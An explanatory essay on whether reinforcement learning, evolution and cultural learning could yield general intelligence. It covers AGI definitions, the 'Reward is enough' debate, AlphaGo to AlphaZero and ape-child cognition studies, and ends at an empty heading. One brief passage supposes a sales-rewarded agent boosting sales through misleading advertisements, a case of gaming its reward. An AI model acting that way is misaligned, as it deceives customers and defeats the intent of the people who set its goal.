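# Could reinforcement learning combined with culture or evolution produce general intelligence, and how long would it take?

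## The question and the human precedent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about the level of a capable human. One way to think about building it is to start from human intelligence, the only kind that almost everyone agrees is general. Human intelligence arose because evolution shaped the brain, each person learned by trial and error, and culture passed on what earlier people had found out. Each of these three processes has a machine counterpart, and some researchers think the right combination of those counterparts is enough to produce AGI.

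Forecasters ask this question because some mixture of evolution, individual learning and culture produced general intelligence in humans, so they can try to estimate what a machine version would require and how long it would take. But the three acted together, and forecasters can't tell from the human case which contributed most or how fast a machine version would run. Developers may have to repeat a very long search if evolution contributed most, but if culture did, much of the result is already in libraries and on the internet, where a machine can read it.

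### What counts as general intelligence

How long it would take also depends on how general intelligence is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI specialists and of forecasters with strong records, uses a demanding definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. No single person could pass this test, because it compares one system with specialists in fields as different as radiology and tax law.

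Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. Their test gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these totals are out of date, but both models differed sharply from humans in one ability. They scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, which a child does all day. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it.

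Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AGI already exists under a looser standard. As Erika Johnson of the university describes their argument, no individual human can do every cognitive task, so a machine should not have to either. They instead propose tiers of evidence, from adequate conversation, through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, to revolutionary discoveries that few people ever make. They hold that current language models have passed all but the last tier.

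One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post from November 2026, considered only intellectual work on a computer and concluded that Anthropic's newest model was "almost" AGI, with gaps in many tasks. Company executives have been less careful. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived or effectively had. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or named a test, and that no test is generally accepted. The best evidence for their claim was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the foundation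 that runs the benchmark, warned against treating these scores as proof. Its reason, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, was that closed, deterministic puzzles leave out most of the messiness of the real world.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the question itself, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that we should instead measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. One can accept the second claim without the first. Fast adaptation is a large part of what evolution gave people, and a machine that had mastered a thousand jobs but needed a year of retraining for the next one would lack the adaptability of an ordinary apprentice.

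Under the loosest definition, training on human text followed by reinforcement learning has already produced general intelligence, but under the demanding definition, how long it would take is still wide open. An intermediate definition requires the ability of one capable person who can pick up unfamiliar work. This is the fairest definition for a comparison with the human case, because the three processes produce capable individuals.

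### The processes themselves

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error. Someone new to a town tries several routes to work and comes to favour the faster ones. In the machine version, an agent acts in a real or simulated environment and receives observations and a numerical reward. A rule called the policy, usually a neural network, chooses each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) stresses that such an agent makes its own training data, in principle without end. In practice it often stops finding anything new. In a small, unchanging world it settles into repeating the same actions, and in a large one it may never find the behaviour that is rewarded. If reward comes only after ten correct choices in a row,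 with four options each time, an agent that picks at random will succeed about once in a million attempts, and until it does there is nothing to reinforce. Self-play, in which an agent competes with copies of itself, eases this problem in games because the opponent is always about as good as the learner.

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model. The model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of mostly human-written text, and training adjusts the network slightly after each wrong guess. Predicting well requires grammar, many facts and some grasp of how arguments run, so the model learns these too. The result, before any reinforcement learning, is called a base model. Its weakness is that the text it learns from is fixed. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that a model trained on everything written before the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum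 physics, would have had no way of predicting the outcome.

Cultural learning means getting knowledge or skill from other people, by imitation, teaching or reading. A person who makes bread from a grandparent's recipe doesn't have to rediscover yeast. In what researchers call cumulative culture, each generation keeps and improves what it inherits, and the result can exceed anything one person could invent. Copying doesn't automatically lead to this. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that where invention takes a lot of effort, imitators can outcompete inventors, leaving less and less worth imitating.

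Evolutionary search can improve a population even if no individual learns anything. A gardener who saves seed only from the sweetest tomatoes will have sweeter tomatoes after some years. On a computer, a program scores many candidate designs, copies the better ones with random changes, discards the rest and repeats. If the candidates can also learn during their lifetimes, the process has a slow outer loop that searches over designs or learning rules, and an inner loop in which each individual learns. In the basic version, offspring inherit the design but none of what the parent learned, so every individual starts learning from scratch.

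### Two recipes

These parts can be combined in two main ways. The first is reinforcement learning that starts from inherited human knowledge. A developer pretrains a base model on human text, then trains it further by trial and error, often with a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as a known correct answer or a suite of software tests. Pretraining solves much of the one-in-a-million problem, because a model trained on thousands of worked proofs will produce a decent attempt at a new one often enough for the reward to have something to strengthen. This method draws on a huge amount of human culture, and indirectly on evolution, because evolved brains produced the text.

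The other recipe runs a learning loop inside an evolutionary one and, in its pure form, borrows very little. Its best-known statement is Jeff Clune's proposal for "AI-generating algorithms" in *AI-GAs* (2019). Clune's precedent is Darwinian evolution, an extremely simple algorithm that produced human intelligence. The proposal has three pillars: searching for network architectures, searching for learning algorithms, and automatically generating environments in which to learn. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that leads up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, restates the plan. It likens the search for learning algorithms to the evolution of intelligence, and the search for architectures to the making of its body. It also finds very little research on generating environments.

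That is a serious gap, because on Earth nobody had to design the environments. Cheetahs and gazelles each evolved to run faster in response to the other, so the task became harder as the animals became more able. Developers have reproduced such arms races in simulation, and the agents learned a succession of increasingly complex skills. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues doubt that arms races alone can continue indefinitely. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of strategies worth trying shrinks as the players improve, and the agents encounter less that is new. They suggest adding the social side of evolution, with groups, relationships and eventually something like culture among the agents.

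A developer could combine the two recipes by running an evolutionary search over ways of training a pretrained model.

### Three senses of "sufficient"

People who say that a recipe is enough for general intelligence may mean that it would work in principle, given unlimited time and computation; that it would work with an amount of computing power and data that somebody could actually obtain; or that it will work soon. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next, and the human precedent mostly bears on the first.

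The human precedent is strong evidence that such a process can produce general intelligence. Evolution, learning and culture did so at least once, and the argument carries over to machines if computers can reproduce the relevant parts of the process. *AI-GAs* mainly argues this way, claiming that its three pillars should produce general AI if people can get them to work well, which is a demanding condition. Clune adds that the approach may prove to be the fastest path, but this only ranks it against other paths and doesn't estimate how long any of them would take.

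The existence of humans shows that evolution can produce general intelligence, but it is little evidence of how hard the search was. Several authors have reasoned that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, clever engineers should manage it before long. Shulman and Bostrom identify a flaw in this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. Anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it did, whether it evolves on every Earth-like planet or on one in a trillion. If it took extraordinary luck, a developer who reran one planet's worth of evolution would most likely end up with something about as intelligent as a clever fish.

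Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that escapes this problem, such as convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same trait. Human observers had to descend from animals with neurons, but their existence didn't require a second lineage to evolve neurons. *Alternative neural systems* argues that neurons probably arose more than once, because the nervous systems of comb jellies are very unlike those of other animals. Biologists still disagree about the family tree this argument relies on. If neurons did arise more than once, their evolution was not a fluke, but the much later steps towards language and culture remain as uncertain as before.

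A method can be capable of producing general intelligence in principle but require too much computation to be useful to anyone alive today. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an Alignment Forum entry, Shulman and Bostrom thought it would take more than a century of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to match the computation behind the evolution of intelligence. Engineers may find shortcuts, though, and a method that starts from human text skips most of evolution's search.

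### How long it took the first time

The dates of the human case are better known than they were, but the early ones are still uncertain. The oldest form of nervous system is the nerve net, a diffuse mesh of neurons without a brain, which survives in jellyfish and their relatives. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* places the first neurons in the common ancestor of those animals and the group that includes insects and humans, and dates the split between the two to over 650 million years ago. Other estimates are as recent as about 550 million years ago. The oldest known fossil of the genus *Homo* is a partial lower jaw from Ledi-Geraru in Ethiopia, about 2.8 million years old.

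*Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) puts the age of the human species at over 300,000 years, based on fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Genetic evidence suggests that the last common ancestor of humans and Neanderthals lived roughly 765,000 to 550,000 years ago, so there is a long period between the two dates with no obvious starting point for the species. The shares in the table are fractions of 600 million years.

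| Step | When it began, or how long it lasts | Share of the time since the first nervous systems |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | about 550 to 650 million years ago, perhaps earlier | 100% |
| Genus *Homo* | about 2.8 million years ago | 0.5% |
| *Homo sapiens* | more than 300,000 years ago | 0.05% |
| Writing | a little over 5,000 years ago | 0.001% |
| One childhood | about 18 years | 0.000003% |

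The processes overlapped, so the rows don't show how much each would require on its own, or that culture requires much less than evolution. Animals learned from experience long before there were people, so for most of its history evolution was acting on brains that could already learn. People taught and copied one another long before anyone could write, and the species kept evolving during that time.

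Each process also needed the ones before it. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) describes the early part of the sequence. Unspecialised cells first coordinated their behaviour, then some cells, such as neurons, specialised in coordination, and then those cells formed tissues and organs. Each stage reorganised what the previous one had produced. On this account, even the top row of the table starts too late, because coordination between cells is older than neurons. Writing spread quickly because people could already talk, and nobody can tell from the dates how long anything similar would have taken to develop among chimpanzees.

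The number of years evolution took is a poor guide to how long a simulation would take. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, and for most of those 600 million years that was rarely greater intelligence. Each round of selection also took as long as animals needed to grow up and breed. A simulation can select for intelligence directly and run through generations faster, but it is limited by the number of arithmetic operations its owner can pay for.

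The same caution applies to the bottom row. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the view that language models lead to human-level intelligence, replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. This is a fair criticism of the machines, but the 17-year-olds have also spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, with brains that evolution prepared for these tasks, and they usually have an instructor.

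## Learning from reward alone

The simplest proposal for building general intelligence is to put an agent in an environment, reward it, and expect it to become generally intelligent through trial and error. Unlike the 17-year-old learner, the agent has neither an evolved brain nor an instructor.

### The loop and the objective

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent uses its policy to choose an action based on the latest observation, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and whatever it has kept from earlier observations. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward. A chess program might receive 0 after every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training updates the policy from time to time.

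The algorithm tries to increase the total reward over time, which may mean giving up some reward now. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, mention several ways of adding rewards up, including a plain sum over a fixed number of steps and an average per step. A very common choice is the expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, and J(π) is the score that training is meant to maximize. R₁ is the reward that follows the first action, R₂ the reward that follows the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, an average over possible outcomes, which is needed because both the environment and the policy may involve chance.

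The choice of γ strongly affects how much an agent values later rewards. If an agent acts once a second and γ is 0.99, a reward ten minutes away counts for about one four-hundredth of an immediate one, so the agent has almost no reason to act for a reward that comes tomorrow. With γ at 0.9999, the same ten-minute delay leaves the reward with 94% of its value. But then thousands of earlier actions might have contributed to each reward, and it is harder to work out which ones did.

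One of the simplest ways to update a policy changes the weights of the neural network, written θ, after each action:

Δθ = η · Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, hₜ is everything it had observed and done up to then, and Gₜ is the discounted reward that followed. The last term, beginning with ∇, is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and η is a small number that scales the change. If Gₜ is negative, the weights move the opposite way and the action becomes less likely.

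This is a very noisy way to learn. When a game of 200 moves ends in a win, the rule strengthens every move the winner made, including the blunders. Blunders turn up more often in defeats, but it takes many games for the noise to average out. Many algorithms therefore also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. A good chess player can similarly tell that she has just ruined her position, and can learn from the mistake before she loses the game.

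### Why reward might be enough

Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made the best-known case for this approach while working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They hypothesise that all the abilities people associate with intelligence serve to maximise reward. Their example is a squirrel that acts only to keep its hunger down. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, hide them in sensible places, remember where they are and bluff rivals who might steal them. The squirrel gets no separate reward for remembering, but it would go hungry if it forgot.

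They extend the argument to language and social skill. An agent that understands a shouted warning avoids harm, and one that can bargain for food, or explain how to grow it, eats better than one that can't. Other agents are part of the environment, so an agent that can predict and influence them will usually get more reward. On this view, an agent needs general intelligence to maximise a single reward in a single environment, if that environment is varied enough to require many different skills.

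The choice of reward also hardly matters. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, drive vehicles, invent quarrying machinery and perhaps set up a company.

This is a stronger claim than the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal can take the form of a reward. A trainer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, such as by rewarding each grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues expect grammar to appear without a specific reward for it. Their evidence is DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, built a method for each, and struggled to make the methods work together. AlphaZero received a reward only for winning and learned all of these skills as a unified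 whole.

### What the argument leaves open

A learner may never find the behaviour that would bring it the most reward. The best possible pebble collector would plausibly be highly intelligent. If an environment gives more reward to agents that can talk, for example, the most rewarding behaviour will include talking, more or less by definition. But an agent that has learned to pick up pebbles by hand gets a steady reward, and time spent learning to talk would bring it nothing for a long while. Through trial and error alone, it would probably keep collecting by hand and never learn to talk.

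Silver and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They define a good agent as one that maximises reward well, perhaps with algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. They conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will become intelligent in practice, which is the claim that matters most for building AGI.

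TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and objects that the support offered for it is mostly the repeated claim that solutions found in nature are consistent with it. This criticism of the general hypothesis seems fair, since it is hard to think of an observation that would refute the hypothesis. The conjecture is easier to test, by building the agent and the environment, although a failure could always mean that the environment was too simple or the algorithm too weak.

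Most of what an agent needs to learn may also already be in its environment. Silver and colleagues list friends, foes, teachers, toys, tools and libraries among the things that shape a human brain. A child who learns to read relies on a writing system that took people thousands of years to develop, and on adults who already know it. An agent in the real human world could use these things too, but it would have to learn in real time. It could learn much faster in a simulation, but somebody would have to create the teachers and libraries, or wait for a population of agents to produce its own.

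Some knowledge has to be there before learning starts. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. They attribute this innate knowledge to evolution in animals and to design in machines. So even on their account, reward during one lifetime isn't quite enough, and they don't estimate how much knowledge evolution or design has to supply.

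The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* argues that whether reward is enough depends on what "reward" means. If it means reproductive success over many generations, the claim is trivially true, because humans exist. The post argues that the claim is mostly false if reward means the signal that trains one brain during one life, because brains also learn in other ways. Its main example is a young bird learning to sing. The part of the bird's brain that controls the notes should get more reward when the song sounds better. But the part that decides how to spend the day should get more reward for practicing when the song is bad, because a bad singer needs the practice. A single reward can't easily train both parts, and the bird's brain uses two.

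Learning from reward can also distort perception. Suppose every part of a man's brain learned to avoid bad outcomes, and he woke while camping to find a huge spider running at him. He might learn to camp somewhere else, but he might equally learn to keep his eyes shut or to stop classifying such shapes as spiders. The post concludes that the parts of a system that form beliefs should learn from the accuracy of their predictions instead of from reward.

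Silver and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They note that an agent may use signals besides reward to learn faster, for example by predicting its next observations and planning with those predictions. The post's author expects them to reply that such a system would still be reinforcement learning, only more sophisticated, and does not object to that version. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call the extra parts. But developers still have to build those parts, and the word "enough" makes this sound easier than it is.

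Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward could produce knowledge, imitation and at least simple language, but they object to combining every goal into one number. Suppose a delivery robot can work in three ways. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for each. No weighted sum of the two scores favours the balanced option, because if the weights add up to 1, it totals 4 and one of the extremes always totals at least 5. The designer could favour the balanced option by giving a single reward at the end, equal to the lower of the two scores, but the robot would then get less guidance along the way.

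Their point about changing goals is more serious. An agent that has only seen the combined number has little basis for adapting when priorities change, whereas one that tracks speed and care separately can switch almost at once. Switching to unfamiliar work is a large part of general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues add that animals have many drives on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours. This last example also supports the other side, because evolution selected only for reproductive success and still produced animals with many drives.

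Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, likens the hypothesis to radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reward and punishment. Silver and colleagues had already distinguished the two, because a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state, such as a memory or a model of the world. This answers the charge of behaviourism but does not explain how an agent builds a good model.

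### From human games to self-play

Most of the evidence that reward can replace human knowledge comes from board games. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. According to Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, AlphaGo's developers first trained it to imitate 100,000 games by strong amateurs, then had it improve by playing against itself.

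In 2017 DeepMind trained a new program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, and it began by playing random moves. For each position, its neural network produced a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used these to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves the search favored and to predict the actual result of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which then gave the network better moves to learn from.

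Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that the program generated 4.9 million games in three days and could beat its predecessor after 36 hours. DeepMind (2017) reports that the program won their match 100 games to 0. AlphaZero, the next version, used the same algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), again without learning from human games.

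| Program | Human games | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | about 100,000 | several months | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), short run | none | 3 days, 4.9 million games of self-play | beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), long run | none | 40 days | stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the top-ranked player, Ke Jie |
| AlphaZero (2018), chess | none | 9 hours, about 44 million games of self-play | beat the chess program Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |

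These results show that human examples are unnecessary in Go and chess, and that self-play can find strategies people had missed. They are weaker evidence that human examples hurt performance. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and search method than the 2016 program, so the 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the human games.

The programs also needed far more practice than people do. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would finish fewer than 200,000, and AlphaGo Zero played about 25 times as many in three days. AlphaZero's method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that mastered chess could not play Go.

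Video games with longer matches and hidden information were harder. In StarCraft II, where players build and command armies in real time, an untrained agent acting at random will almost never find a sound strategy. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in 2019, therefore began by imitating recordings of human matches, then trained against a league of other versions of itself. OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the five-a-side battle game Dota 2, learned without human matches and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. However, it needed the equivalent of thousands of years of play, and the choice of characters was restricted. Its developers also wrote a detailed reward function that gave credit for intermediate successes as well as for winning.

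DeepMind's DreamerV3 is a more encouraging example of learning without human data. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a game of exploring and building, without learning from human play. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, mine stone and iron, make better and better tools and dig deep, which takes thousands of actions in the right order. DreamerV3 learned a model that predicted the consequences of its actions and did much of its practice inside that model, so it needed much less real play than OpenAI Five. But its developers also rewarded it for obtaining the items a player needs along the way, such as a wooden pickaxe. The agent could learn from these rewards which steps mattered, which is a good part of what a human beginner would want to know.

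### What games supply and the world does not

A game has exact rules, and a program that has them can work out what each move would lead to. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, did without part of this advantage. It learned to predict the course of a game without being given the rules in advance, and played about as well as AlphaZero.

Fast, cheap simulation is harder to do without. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second during its three days of training, for a total of 4.9 million. If each game had been a week-long laboratory experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 94,000 years. Running experiments in parallel saves time, but each one costs money and materials, and many can't be undone.

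A game also has an undisputed score. The goal of chess is to win, so a program that wins more often is better at it. But if a company rewards an agent for sales, the agent may increase them with misleading advertisements. For good teaching or good government, no simple score exists.

Silver and Sutton (2025), two of the leading advocates of reinforcement learning, concede in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that game-playing agents never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. AlphaZero was already superhuman at board games in 2018, and researchers looking for generality then turned largely to models trained on human text.

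### The return to experience

Sutton had made the general argument for relying on learning in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises the essay as saying that the biggest advances have come from systems that use a great deal of computing power and little built-in knowledge, while researchers who wrote their own intuitions into their programs eventually lost out. The replacement of AlphaGo by AlphaGo Zero fits this pattern, and so does the success of language models, which also apply a simple method with enormous computing power. This pattern is therefore good evidence for learning over hand-written rules, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should learn from reward or from human text.

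Silver and Sutton argue that agents should learn from reward because the human text that can still improve a strong model is running out, and because human text can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They propose agents that learn continually over months or years instead of in short conversations, and that act through computers and instruments. Rewards would come from measured consequences instead of a person's opinion of the agent's plan. A health assistant, for example, might learn from the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep. The agents would also plan with their own models of the world, and might reason in ways unlike human language.

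To deal with the missing score, Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine such measurements into a reward that suits the user's request, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This reintroduces a small amount of human judgement. It also relies on users noticing when something has gone wrong, which is easier with a tasteless cake than with a flawed drug trial. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time, and suggest that this may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

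Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about a hundred million more by trial and error, while a proof checker confirmed which ones were valid. Mathematics is unusually close to a game, because a program can check a proof exactly and with little computation. Since the human proofs gave AlphaProof a starting point from which trial and error could find more, it is better evidence for combining inheritance with experience than for experience alone.

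Silver has since set out to test the purer version. He left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company registered in November 2025. The company aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every important way. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, describes the plan as a "superlearner" that acquires everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs from its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* relays an interview in which Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided an incredible shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable source. This goes further than his paper with Sutton, in which they hoped to reconcile AlphaZero's power of discovery with the breadth that models had gained from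 human data.

The company can afford a serious attempt. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. By September it had hired three of Silver's former colleagues from AlphaStar, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run its reinforcement learning. Investors evidently have confidence in Silver and his team, but their investment is weak evidence of whether the method will work outside games.

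Much will depend on where the superlearner learns. Sequoia's announcement places it in "a world built to teach it", which suggests an artificial environment. Such an environment would again offer the speed and safety of games, but the company would have to solve the problem that the 2021 paper set aside, of making an environment rich enough to require general intelligence. Sutton, who has co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, has reason to be sceptical of any such world. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", that the real world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its picture of it. If they are right, a superlearner that had mastered its artificial world would still have most of its learning to do.

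## What culture contributes to human intelligence

Unlike Silver's superlearner, people don't have to learn about the world from scratch, because they have parents, teachers and books. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Tomasello argue that this is the main reason humans can do so much more than other apes. They think a human working alone is not vastly better than a chimpanzee at solving problems, but that humans are far better at learning from one another, so each generation can start from what the last one knew. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, after the tool that turns only one way, because accurate copying stops a group from slipping back to a worse technique before somebody improves on the current one.

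### Why nobody could work out seal hunting alone

In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retells one of Henrich's examples, seal hunting in the Arctic. In winter the seals live under the sea ice and come up to breathe at small holes, which snow often hides. A hunter has to find a hole, judge whether a seal still uses it, and wait beside it without scaring the seal away. He needs a harpoon whose head comes off inside the seal and stays tied to a line, because a wounded seal would otherwise escape under the ice. He also has to make the harpoon, mostly from bone, antler and sinew. Then he has to prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison him, with almost no firewood available.

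A clever newcomer could probably think of some of these steps, but most of them are useless without the others. A hunter will catch nothing with a perfect harpoon at an abandoned hole or a bad harpoon at the right one, and in either case he won't know which part to fix. An agent that must make ten correct choices in a row before it gets any reward has the same problem, except that the hunter starves if his search takes more than a few weeks. If the meat makes him ill two days later, he also has little evidence of which step he got wrong.

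A child who grows up among seal hunters does not have to work out how to hunt seals and can instead copy the whole procedure, including parts that nobody can explain. Later the child may change one detail, and others copy the change if it seems to work. Over many generations the procedure can become better than anything one person could have designed. Patel suggests that this slow process could be seen as a kind of reinforcement learning by the whole culture.

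The example is convincing evidence that no one could invent all of it in a lifetime. It is weaker evidence that individual thinking contributed little, since somebody had to notice each improvement, and some of those people may have understood why it worked.

### Comparing children with other apes

Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested the thesis directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. If a larger brain makes people better at all kinds of thinking, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every sort of task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from others, young children should be far ahead on social tasks but about level on physical ones, at least before school has taught them much.

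The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of food that had moved. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, and working out what another person saw or wanted. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

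| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using noise to infer where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

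The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. The largest gap was in learning from a demonstration. Henrich's and Tomasello's account depends most on this gap, but only three trials tested that skill.

Humans designed the tests and a human ran them, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, apes did not score significantly differently when a member of their own species replaced the human. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, so shyness doesn't explain their low scores.

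The physical results are harder to interpret. Children beat both apes on three of the four causal tasks, but the average hides this because they lost badly on the fourth, which required them to use a stick. Herrmann and colleagues therefore mention the possibility that humans specialise in understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. This would make the human advantage more general than the cultural thesis allows.

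Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same battery to 18 macaques and baboons and found that they performed about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Apes may be less special than people assume, or the battery may be too coarse to detect real differences between species. If it is too coarse, it could also miss a real difference between chimpanzees and children, so their equal scores on the physical tasks are weak evidence that they are equally good at physical reasoning. This problem affects the large gap on the social tasks much less, because the battery did detect that gap.

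The thesis also requires that people learn from others what they couldn't have discovered alone. Lewis Dean and colleagues tried to reproduce this in 2012 with a puzzle box that opened in three stages, each with a better reward than the one before. They gave it to separate groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two members reached the last stage. Only one chimpanzee and no capuchins reached it. The successful children had taught and copied one another and shared rewards, and none of the 11 children who received no such help reached the last stage.

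Dean and colleagues concluded that these social skills were responsible for the difference, but they hadn't tested any children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams, Dean and colleagues (2020) did so in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*. They gave the same box to 35 children, each for a single session of up to 20 minutes, whereas the original groups had five half-hour sessions. Nine of the children working alone reached the last stage, compared with 15 of the 35 in the groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups did better at the first stage, which only 8 of their members failed to open, compared with 19 of the children working alone. Reindl and colleagues suspect that company mainly made the children keener to try.

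Some four-year-olds could solve the box on their own, so it can't show that culture takes people beyond what they could do alone. This is only weak evidence against the thesis, because a nursery-school experiment can't include a task comparable to surviving in the Arctic.

Chimpanzees may also be better learners than the 10% in the table suggests. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), chimpanzees that had failed to work out a skill for themselves learned it socially after others had been taught it. If this ability is enough for culture to accumulate, chimpanzees should have more accumulated culture than they do. Accumulation seems more likely to depend on how accurately and how often animals copy, so a difference of degree between species could have very large effects.

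### How a group can lose what it knows

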